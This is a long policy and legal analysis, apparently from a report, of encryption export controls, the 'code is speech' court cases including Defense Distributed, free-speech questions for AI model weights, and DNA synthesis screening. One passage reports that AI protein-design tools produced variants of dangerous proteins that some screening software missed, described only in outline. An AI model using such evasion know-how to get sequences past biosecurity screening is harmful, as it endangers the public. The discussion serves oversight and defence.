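It is also hard to say how much the delay helped, because the intelligence the NSA collected in those years is secret. Police had warned that criminals would hide behind encryption, but Blaze reports that in 2010, a decade after the controls ended, investigators encountered it in only six of 3,194 wiretaps and could still get the evidence every time. This is weak evidence about foreign intelligence, or about the messaging apps that later encrypted conversations by default. The NSA also tried to make up for the loss. Documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 describe a long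 campaign to break encryption and secretly weaken commercial products.

### Coverage, evasion and burden

The controls covered large American software companies very well, which mattered because the United States accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales. The controls hardly covered free software, and they did not reach the major powers, which wrote their own ciphers. The NSA kept easy access to ordinary foreign traffic, but the controls did nothing to help it read the traffic of some of its most important targets.

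The controls worked mainly on people who used whatever software came with their computer, since anyone who made an effort could easily get around them. According to the National Research Council, hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download an encryption program, and from 1997 a free add-on called Fortify gave export versions of Netscape's browser 128-bit encryption. Companies also had legal ways around the controls. An American firm could sell a product without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add its own. RSA Data Security announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

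The export rules harmed lawful users in several ways. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, predicted that American companies would lose between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The government dropped most of the controls less than two years later, so nobody can check that forecast. A multinational company described a smaller but clearer harm to the National Research Council. It said intruders had copied files from its customer-support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site.

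The controls were still weakening security fifteen years after they ended. They had also limited the public keys in exportable products to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. By 2015, breaking a 512-bit public key took only hours. Many websites and devices still contained the old export mode, although almost nobody used it on purpose. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone intercepting a connection could force a vulnerable browser to use the weak keys and then steal passwords. Kehl and colleagues report that it affected Android and Apple devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. Another team found a similar flaw, Logjam, two months later.

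Software companies share the blame, since they could have removed the export mode after 2000. But the mode existed only because the government had required a weaker product for foreigners, and by 2015 it was putting Americans at risk too.

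## Is an instruction file protected speech? The court rulings

While software companies lobbied against the encryption rules, two professors challenged them in court as censorship. Both men wanted to publish source code, the text of a program as people write it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", so the government may ban a machine much more easily than an explanation of one. Code is hard to fit into that rule because a cryptographer can read a program to learn how a cipher works, and a computer can run the same program to encrypt a message.

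American judges usually take such cases in two steps. They first ask whether the First Amendment covers the activity. It covers films and music but not bank robbery, even if the robber intends to express an idea. If the activity is covered, they ask how good a reason the government needs to restrict it. A law aimed at what people say usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A law that restricts speech while pursuing another aim faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

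Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that block publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Examples include a court order against a magazine article and a requirement to get a licence before publishing. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor must decide quickly, allow a prompt court ruling, and bear the burden of proof. If source code is speech, export licensing rules for it have to meet similar standards.

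### Source code in the encryption cases

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the source code and discuss it with other scientists, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one.

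Programmers can read source code, but a computer can't run it until another program translates it into object code, which is meant for machines. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work, so the First Amendment covered it. The majority took no position on object code, as Krause (2026) points out in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the most important recent ruling on the subject.

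The majority then held that the licence rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would harm national security or foreign policy, they had no firm deadline for a final decision, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge disagreed with the majority's starting premise. He called encryption source code "a building tool" whose main purpose is to encrypt messages, even if academics also learn from it.

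The ruling never became binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. As with the textbook that Phil Karn had asked about, he could send the printed chapter abroad freely but needed a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court found it sufficient that programmers could use code this way, and did not ask how often they did. A judge would consider what the code makes a computer do only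 later, when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for that step without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

### Three audiences for DVD software

The DVD case reached the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, in 2001. Eric Corley was appealing against Judge Kaplan's order to take down DeCSS and the links to it. The appeals court considered separately the different audiences to which a programmer might be said to communicate through code:

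- **The computer.** Commands to a machine are never speech in the constitutional sense.
- **The user.** Code that tells a user something may or may not be speech. A year earlier the same court had refused to protect a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, because the customers were supposed to obey it without thinking. A human who only has to click a button doesn't turn a machine's work into speech.
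- **Another programmer.** The First Amendment covers code that tells a fellow programmer something. That includes object code, since some experts can read it.

Corley's posting reached the third audience, so the First Amendment covered it, but he still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban because Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock films, regardless of what the program might also teach a reader.

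The judges in these three cases roughly said that "code is speech", as campaigners have often put it, but none of the cases left a programmer with a lasting ruling against a restriction. *Corley* matters most for gun files, because it shows that a government can accept that a file is speech and still ban people from distributing it because of what it makes a machine do.

### The Liberator files

Cody Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, put the files for a single-shot plastic pistol, the Liberator, online in early May 2013. Within days the State Department told the company to take them down while officials decided whether the files needed an export licence. People had already downloaded about 100,000 copies in two days, and file-sharing sites had copies that the company could not remove. Officials took almost two years to decide that the export rules applied, and did so a month after the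 company sued.

In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, refused to let Defense Distributed publish its files while the lawsuit continued. Its main reason was that if the company published and then lost, the files would stay online forever, but if it waited and won, it could publish then. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. Judge Edith Jones dissented, calling the government's action a prior restraint. The majority's argument would justify a temporary ban on almost any digital file, and such a ban can last years. The argument was also weaker for the Liberator, which anyone could still download elsewhere. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the docket on Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

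The government then changed its position. In a settlement made public in July 2018, the State Department agreed to let the company publish the files and to pay almost $40,000 of its costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the settlement. More states joined the suit later. In August, Lasnik accepted that his order restricted speech, but said the company could still mail or email the files to people inside the United States. The company promptly began selling them on USB drives.

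In his final ruling, in November 2019, Lasnik found that the State Department had changed its rules unlawfully, partly because it had failed to notify Congress. The ruling did not depend on free speech.

In January 2020 the government tried again, with rules that moved most ordinary firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce Department doesn't normally control anything that is already public, but it made an exception for certain gun files. A person needs a licence to post a file on the internet if it meets two conditions:

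1. It is for a complete firearm, or for a frame or receiver, the main part that holds the others together.
2. It is in a format such as G-code, "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled cutting machine.

The rule therefore doesn't cover a book of drawings, or a disk passed between people inside the country. It follows the logic of *Corley* by singling out the version of a design that is closest to a command. But someone can post only the 3D model and argue that the file isn't ready for a machine, even though a slicer can turn it into G-code in minutes.

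The states challenged this rule too, and Lasnik blocked the part on gun files. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit overruled him by two votes to one, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions about what belongs on the State Department's list. The Commerce rule has applied to gun files since then. Eight years of dispute over the federal controls produced no final ruling on whether the files are speech.

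### New Jersey's distribution offence

Several states did not want to depend on export rules, which do not cover a file sent from Texas to New Jersey. New Jersey's law of November 2018 makes it a crime to distribute to anyone in the state, except a licensed gun manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm, a magazine or any component. The law covers files sent by any means, including from outside the state. Defense Distributed's lawyers, Josh Blackman and Charles Flores, point out in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the law's definition of "distribute" also covers advertising a file or attempting to share it. The offence carries five to ten years in prison.

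Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had already sued New Jersey in Texas in July 2018 over the attorney general's threat of legal action. They later added the new law to the case. The courts then spent years deciding where the case should be heard. A Texas judge transferred it to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that the transfer was wrong, but by then it could only ask for the case back, not order its return. The New Jersey court refused, and in September 2023 it dismissed the case. It offered the plaintiffs a chance to add facts about what their files express, but they declined.

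On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously upheld the dismissal. Krause, who wrote the opinion, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but rejected the idea that it always does. She thought the Sixth Circuit was wrong to compare code with music, because a score has no purely practical use, whereas code can make something happen without expressing anything. To show that an act can teach something without being speech, she borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who wrote in 2000 that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one.

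The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information and that sharing information is speech. Krause responded by citing older cases on aeronautical charts, which courts have treated more like a compass than a book because pilots rely on them without question.

Judges in the Third Circuit must now use the facts of each case to decide whether code is protected speech. They have to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed described its files so vaguely in its complaint that the court could not apply this test. It listed file types "about firearm components" without explaining which ones a printer could use, and it included text files about gun laws, though New Jersey's statute doesn't restrict such files. It said every file had technical, artistic and political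 value but gave no details.

Both sides have described the ruling in ways that suit them. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by lawyers who supported New Jersey in the case, overstates the ruling in its title, because the court never decided whether the First Amendment covers gun files. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) plays down a real loss for plaintiffs by saying the dismissal rested largely on "legal technicalities", since the court also set a new test that they must pass before the government has to justify anything. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) identifies some benefit for technology companies, which can now cite the ruling to claim protection for code that judges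 consider expressive.

A better-prepared plaintiff might well pass the test. An engineer could testify that designers study such models, change them and publish the results with comments. Defense Distributed may have declined to add such evidence because it wanted a ruling that protected all code.

### Where the case stands

The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case, according to Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it. New Jersey chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response on 24 September. A single justice can make such a request, and it doesn't mean the Court will hear the case, according to Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, on a pro-gun website. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November.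 The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) lists no decision since, so the law remained in force in early December 2026.

Blackman and Flores argue that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a court should consider what code does. A judge in the Sixth Circuit treats source code as speech and then weighs its practical effects against the government's reasons, while in the Third Circuit those effects can keep the First Amendment out of the case altogether. They also cite a 2022 ruling by the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which said that every appeals court to consider the issue had agreed that code is speech, but the government had conceded that point, which weakens the ruling as support. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision, a federal judge in Florida called its approach "persuasive" and used it to deny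 temporary protection to CTRLPew, another plaintiff with a claim about code.

Even if the plaintiffs won at the Supreme Court, New Jersey's restrictions on the files might survive. If the justices adopted the Sixth Circuit's rule, New Jersey would have to justify its law, and it could argue, as the film studios did, that the law restricts only what the files make a machine do. The plaintiffs would reply that the law singles out files by subject. Since 2015, after *Corley* was decided, the Supreme Court has usually applied strict scrutiny to such laws. New Jersey would also have to explain how much good the law does. Blackman and Flores say people have downloaded the company's files millions of times. They use the figure to show the size of the audience, but it also suggests that a New Jersey resident who wants a copy can probably find one.

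The law has changed Defense Distributed's behaviour, though. Since 2020 the company has screened visitors to its site, and it refuses people abroad and New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence. A prosecutor can get a known publisher to do this if it has a business to protect.

Later laws will raise the same issue. Farrar writes in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that New York's 2026 law on 3D printers also makes it a felony to distribute gun-printing code without the required licences. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that treat some kits of unfinished parts as firearms, but Farrar notes that the Court did not consider whether the instructions are more like speech or a part.

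The Australian state of New South Wales has gone much further. Since 2015, merely possessing a digital blueprint for 3D-printing a gun has been a crime there, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Australia's constitution has no general guarantee of free speech, and its courts recognise only an implied freedom to communicate about politics and government. The owner of a pistol file therefore has little basis for a free-speech defence.

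### Model weights

None of these cases involved AI. Model weights fit the old categories badly because even an expert can't read them, while a patient programmer can follow object code one instruction at a time. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Kerr's point about the bank robber supports him, because being able to learn something from a file doesn't make every transfer of the file speech.

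There are also good arguments for treating weights as protected speech. Scientists publish weights so that others can repeat their experiments and study how models work, much as Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle. Lee Tien, a lawyer for EFF, argued in *Publishing Software as a Speech Act* (2000) that courts should look at what a person means to communicate by publishing a program. On that view, a university laboratory that releases weights alongside a paper has a good claim to protection, even if nobody can read the numbers directly. The laboratory could probably satisfy the Third Circuit's test too, because that test depends on how people use a file. But the same release gives everyone a working model, and *Corley* allows a government to restrict a file because of its function.

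Language models are different because their function is to produce words. DeCSS unlocked films and a pistol file moves a print head, so a judge could separate what the code did from any ideas it expressed. Banning a model's weights because its output might include instructions for making a pathogen is partly a ban on the instructions themselves. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment protects much of what AI models produce, largely because people have a right to receive information and to use tools to express themselves. Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the output isn't anyone's speech, since the developer doesn't know what the model will produce and the user didn't write it.

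The government's stated reason therefore matters. It would have a stronger case for restricting weights if its reason were that the model can break into computers on its own, which is close to what DeCSS did to DVDs. Its case would be weaker if it objected to the model's opinions, or to information that anyone can find in a library. Many dangers fall between these, including step-by-step help with a weapon. Judges would probably give the government some leeway if it could show a serious threat. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing the sale of TikTok, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because of national security concerns.

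If weights are speech, requiring developers to get a licence before release is a prior restraint. The Bernstein ruling suggests that such a scheme would need limited grounds for refusal, a final deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to a court. A short deadline would be hard to combine with months of safety testing. A voluntary review, like the one the president set up in June 2026, mostly avoids the prior restraint problem as long as companies really can decline.

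Rules on weights that a company wants to keep secret raise far fewer free-speech problems, because a duty to protect the file from thieves doesn't stop anyone from speaking. The same reasoning applies to the rule the Commerce Department issued and abandoned in 2025, which covered only unpublished weights. Free speech is therefore an obstacle mainly when the developer wants to publish, which is also when a control on the file is hardest to enforce.

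### Buying a chip or a printer

Someone who wants to buy a machine has a much weaker free-speech claim. Buying a chip or a printer communicates nothing, even if the owner will later use it to write a novel or make a sculpture. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that New York could close a bookshop because customers used it for prostitution, even though the closure stopped the shop's book sales. The law New York applied was unrelated to bookselling.

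A government still can't single out the tools of speech for a burden that falls mainly on a few publishers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that was paid almost entirely by a few large newspapers. An AI company might compare a cap on training compute to a ration on newsprint. That comparison would be strongest if officials applied the cap only to companies whose models they disliked, and much weaker if the cap covered every very large training run for safety reasons.

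Export controls on chips are even safer from First Amendment challenges, because they mainly affect foreign buyers. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. American sellers do have such rights, but the controls restrict their sales rather than their speech.

A rule that makes the machine inspect files is more open to a free-speech challenge than a rule about who may buy it. Farrar reports that free-speech advocates fear print-blocking software could later stop people from making protest symbols, and mentions the 3D-printed whistles that demonstrators have used against immigration agents. If the government required printers to block such designs because of their message, it would be censoring the printers' owners. A requirement to block only working gun parts raises the same question as New Jersey's law, plus a practical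 one about how many harmless objects would be blocked by mistake.

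## Can a supplier recognise a dangerous order? DNA synthesis screening

Suppliers of synthetic DNA have been trying to tell dangerous orders from harmless ones for about twenty years. This is easier than detecting gun parts on a 3D printer, because a DNA sequence is more informative than a list of print-head movements and the customer has to give a name and an address.

DNA suppliers started checking orders after some alarming demonstrations. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemically made DNA, and in 2005 others rebuilt the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. In 2006 a newspaper bought a piece of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly vetted the buyer. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes how the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of suppliers, responded by promoting checks on orders and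 customers. No law required its members to do these checks.

### How a supplier checks an order

Practice varies between companies. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, set out recommended steps for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American partnership of companies, universities and government:

1. A new customer opens an account. The supplier confirms the customer's identity and looks for the name, institution and country on lists of buyers it may not serve.
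2. The customer submits a sequence and says who will use it and whether it contains anything dangerous. A scientist who declares a dangerous sequence can send supporting documents straight away and avoid questions later.
3. Software compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that help to make an organism or a toxin dangerous.
4. If the software finds a match, an expert decides whether it is a real one.
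5. If it is, the supplier asks for evidence that the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. Publications, a grant number or the name of the institution's biosafety officer can all help.
6. If the evidence is not good enough, the supplier refuses the order. If it also has reason to think that the customer may break the law, it tells the FBI.

According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software usually compares both the DNA sequence and the protein it would produce. Comparing the protein is useful because the genetic code can encode most of a protein's building blocks in several ways, so different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

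Judging the customer is much harder to standardise. A university virologist has a long public record, but a new company may have almost none, and foreign customers often have different kinds of documents. Mackelprang also reports, from conversations with suppliers, that they disagree widely about which orders to report to the police.

### Length cutoffs and false alarms

Every screening rule has a minimum length, because very short sequences match almost everything. DNA has four letters, so a ten-letter sequence has about a million possible versions (4¹⁰). Any one of them should appear by chance roughly 3,000 times in a random sequence as long as the human genome. A 50-letter sequence has about 10³⁰ possible versions, so chance matches almost never occur.

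Most false alarms at that length come from shared ancestry. Dangerous bacteria and their harmless relatives have inherited many of the same genes for digesting sugar or copying DNA. A 50-letter piece can specify at most 16 of a protein's building blocks, compared with 66 for a 200-letter piece, so the software has less information to distinguish a dangerous gene from a similar harmless one.

A supplier that checks only long orders misses part of what people can make, because laboratories routinely join short pieces of DNA into longer ones. The White House's 2024 framework therefore set the minimum length for screening at 200 letters at first and planned to lower it to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A much lower minimum would also cover primers, the pieces of about 20 letters that biologists order in huge numbers for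 routine tests.

Because dangerous orders are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders a year, ten of them from people who intend harm, and its software flags all ten along with 1% of the rest. Experts would have to examine about 10,000 orders to find those ten. At half an hour each, that is 5,000 hours of work, or about three full-time jobs. If the software flagged 3% of harmless orders, the supplier would need nine people, who would see 3,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one and could easily get into the habit of approving everything.

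Suppliers and the government disagreed about this trade-off from the start. The first federal guidance, in 2010, recommended a "Best Match" method, in which software checks only the known sequence most similar to the order and flags the order if that sequence belongs to a controlled pathogen. The method is easy to automate and gives every supplier the same answer. IGSC's members instead had a person read the whole list of similar sequences, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Human review catches more, but it takes longer and depends on the reader's judgement.

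Improving the list of sequences of concern would help more than changing the cutoff. Mackelprang recommends listing a bacterial or fungal gene only if experiments have shown that it causes disease or makes it worse. Removing genes that the organism needs just to live and reproduce would prevent many of the false alarms caused by harmless relatives.

### What the tests have found

There are three ways to test a supplier. An examiner can send a set of sequences and mark the answers, which tests the software, but the examiner learns little about how the staff would treat a real customer. An auditor can read the supplier's records, but they may be incomplete. A tester can also place real orders under realistic names and see what arrives. This last method is the most informative but also the most awkward, because a supplier that screens properly may report the tester to the FBI.

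The best-known test with real orders took place in 2023. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. They published the results in *Nature Communications* in 2026 and called for the law to control such fragments as well as the complete virus.

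Selling the fragments was legal, and making a virus from them takes a good deal more laboratory work. Some suppliers may have recognised the sequence and decided that the buyer was respectable, which an outsider could not distinguish from failing to notice it. But it is hard to explain 36 out of 38 in this way alone. The result shows at least that in 2023 a supplier's promise to screen did not guarantee that it would refuse this kind of order.

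A second test examined whether screening software would catch dangerous proteins redesigned by AI. The software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI tools can now change a protein's sequence while preserving its function, if the design works. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*.

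Thousands of the variants went undetected. The researchers then worked with the screening companies on an update, and in a second trial the programs caught 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to be harmful, according to GlobalSpec. Because that figure covers only those variants, it isn't directly comparable with the thousands missed before. The researchers did all of this on computers without making the proteins, many of which might not have worked.

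The remaining 3% is less worrying when a supplier does the screening than it would be if a device did, because a device's owner could keep trying designs in private. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats a warning by Wittmann and colleagues that better design tools will soon require stronger screening. Somebody will therefore have to keep paying for updates, as central banks do for the banknote check.

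A more basic problem is that screening programs sometimes give different verdicts on whether a sequence is dangerous. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, published in 2026, describes a collection of 1.1 million test sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives, ordinary laboratory organisms and artificial constructs. Four screening systems gave the same verdict on more than 80% of them. The collection deliberately included many hard cases, so agreement on ordinary orders is probably much higher. Experts from across the field then wrote common rules for viruses that could cause human pandemics, for controlled toxins and for some kinds of low-risk genes.

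Four programs can give the same answer and all miss the same thing, but the government cannot fairly fail a supplier if the programs' answers differ. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has also built a test set, and Mackelprang says industry generally accepts its pass marks. EBRC was running its own exercise with real orders in mid-2025.

### American rules since 2010

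The Department of Health and Human Services published its first guidance for suppliers in 2010, when no other national government had issued any, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The guidance was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA. By 2023 laboratories could easily convert one kind of genetic material into another, and many had benchtop synthesizers, according to the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). The revised guidance was still voluntary, but it therefore covered all types of synthetic genetic material and added advice for customers and makers of benchtop synthesizers.

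The White House's April 2024 framework was the first to make screening a condition of funding. Anyone who received federal funds for life-science research would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. The first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In June 2026, more than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the office to ask whether a replacement existed (Ossoff 2026). That month, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* described the path forward as uncertain (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey 2026).

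The replacement finally came on 5 November 2026. Meanwhile Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill, S. 3741, that would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) gives its text. The three schemes differ mainly in whom they bind and who checks the suppliers:

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
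| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science money | Recipients of federal life-science money | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesizers to people in the United States |
| Shortest sequence checked | 200 letters, then 50 | 50 letters | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Who checks suppliers | Mostly the suppliers themselves | NIST, which will test suppliers and their software | Auditors, with test orders at random times |
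| Main penalty | Loss of eligible customers | Loss of funding for the buyer, and a ban of up to five years | Up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organisation |
| Status | Replaced | In full force from October 2027 | Not passed |

The new policy's penalties fall mainly on the scientists who buy DNA. According to NTI, one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives the university a strong reason to control purchasing. Suppliers that want to sell to these scientists must keep records for at least eight years. The companies that run the screening software must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, so reporting no longer depends entirely on suppliers, which might not report an order for fear of losing the customer.

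Biosecurity experts gave the policy a cautious welcome. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA"), Wang's (2026) Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. But Endy doubted that NIST would get enough money for all the work it has to do in a short time. Esvelt, who ran the 1918 test, pointed out that the policy does not cover DNA pieces shorter than 50 letters or scientists without federal funding. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

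S. 3741 would partly address both problems. It would cover private buyers, and it would let suppliers, who now see only their own orders, compare suspicious ones through a system that keeps their customers' secrets. The bill would also create a faster process for universities with good records, exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks, and set up a quick procedure for adding new dangers to the list. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would then have to review them at least every two years.

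The bill covers only sales to people in the United States, so an American company could sell to a foreign customer without screening the order. NTI wants Congress to close that gap and to combine the bill with a similar one in the House. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

### Other countries and the voluntary market

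Few other governments require screening. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a larger biotechnology law. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, expected legislators to find that law hard to reject. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register certain equipment and biological materials and bars individuals from owning them, but it doesn't explicitly require DNA suppliers to screen orders. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that many suppliers, especially in poorer countries, are under no explicit screening rule.

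Most large suppliers screen anyway. IGSC said in 2017 that its members had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. IFP expects screening to work well when 80% of companies do it, which is a different measure. If 40 of the roughly 200 firms that make gene-length DNA had 80% of the capacity, a buyer who avoided them would still have 160 to choose from. There is no good public figure for the share of companies that screen.

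Screening also has to detect dangerous orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets two targets for 2030: more than 80% of companies should screen, and 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order, 72% of all companies would catch it. A buyer who chose a company at random would then have a 28% chance of obtaining the sequence, compared with 20% if screening never failed. The 2023 test suggests that the industry was very far from either figure, at least for fragments of that virus.

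Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want a law, since they pay for checks their competitors can skip. In June 2026 several American manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed too. The letter, which appears in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, argues that records would help investigators trace a threat that got past screening, and would deter people who know their orders can be traced.

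### Benchtop synthesizers

Suppliers can screen DNA orders only when customers buy from them. A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so the check has to move from about 200 companies to every laboratory that owns a machine. Current machines make fairly short pieces, but in *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, Srimokla and Petrie (2026) expect them to produce large parts of viral genomes within a few years.

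One response is to check the buyer of the machine. The 2024 framework called on manufacturers to vet customers and track machines that changed hands. It also directed them to sell special chemicals for the machines only to legitimate users, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. This last rule can make a stolen synthesizer useless if it runs only on its maker's cartridges, because the thief can't buy more. But vetting a laboratory once gives little indication of what each of its members will make over the next ten years.

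The November 2026 policy's check on each job applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that many machines already in use could still be misused, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it.

Srimokla and Petrie published a preliminary design for a machine that could enforce such a rule against its own owner. Petrie had already worked on similar hardware for AI chips, and the design borrows two of its three layers from there. It adds a separate processor to the synthesizer, which works as follows:

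1. The processor checks the sequence against a database of dangerous ones, or sends it in disguised form to an outside service. Either way, the result is a signed record that the sequence passed. The record contains only a hash, or fingerprint, of the sequence.
2. The processor sends this record to a regulator, along with the machine's identity number and a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old approval.
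3. The regulator can ask for more before it agrees, such as a certificate from the operator's biosafety office or a code from a security key. It can also time the machine's replies to estimate where it is, as Nvidia's software does for chips.
4. If the regulator approves, it signs the request. The processor then takes the fingerprint of the sequence that the machine is about to make, and stops the job if it doesn't match the approved one.

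The third layer is new. Checking an AI chip's instructions covers most of what it will do, because the chip does arithmetic. But someone with tools might interfere with a synthesizer's chemistry after the regulator has approved the file. The design therefore includes sealed parts, authenticated cartridges, and sensors that measure what the machine does during a run. If the readings don't fit the approved sequence, the machine stops and can destroy the product.

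The regulator would have a record of every job, which could help investigators trace a pathogen to its source. Laboratories would still keep their sequences private because the regulator would see only fingerprints.

They would also depend on the regulator whenever they used the machine, since it would not run without approval. For laboratories without a permanent internet connection, Srimokla and Petrie suggest issuing approvals in advance for particular sequences, with an expiry date. The November policy similarly allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could approve any request, so the design would have several regulators sign each one.

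Srimokla and Petrie want the design to stop skilled hobbyists and small teams with a workshop, whom they consider most likely to misuse a machine. They don't claim that it would stop a government, or anyone able to build a synthesizer from scratch. The aim is sensible, but so far the design exists only on paper. Nobody has shown how much it would add to the price of a synthesizer, or how often the sensors would ruin a legitimate experiment.

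### Burden, coverage, evasion and delay

Most orders place little burden on lawful users, because software clears them without anyone noticing. The burden falls mainly on scientists who work with dangerous pathogens, and on new or foreign laboratories that find it harder to prove who they are. Esvelt expects the new policy to give university biosafety officers much more work. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a rule that covers every supplier would make screening cheaper, because suppliers would share the cost of better tools and none could undercut the others by skipping the checks. This is plausible, since AI has already made customer checks much cheaper.

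Screening covers a large share of the DNA sold, but it is unclear what share of suppliers screen. From October 2027, coverage should be much better for federally funded American scientists, who do most of the country's research on human pathogens. But someone planning an attack would probably order as a private customer, and the policy only encourages suppliers to treat private customers the same way.

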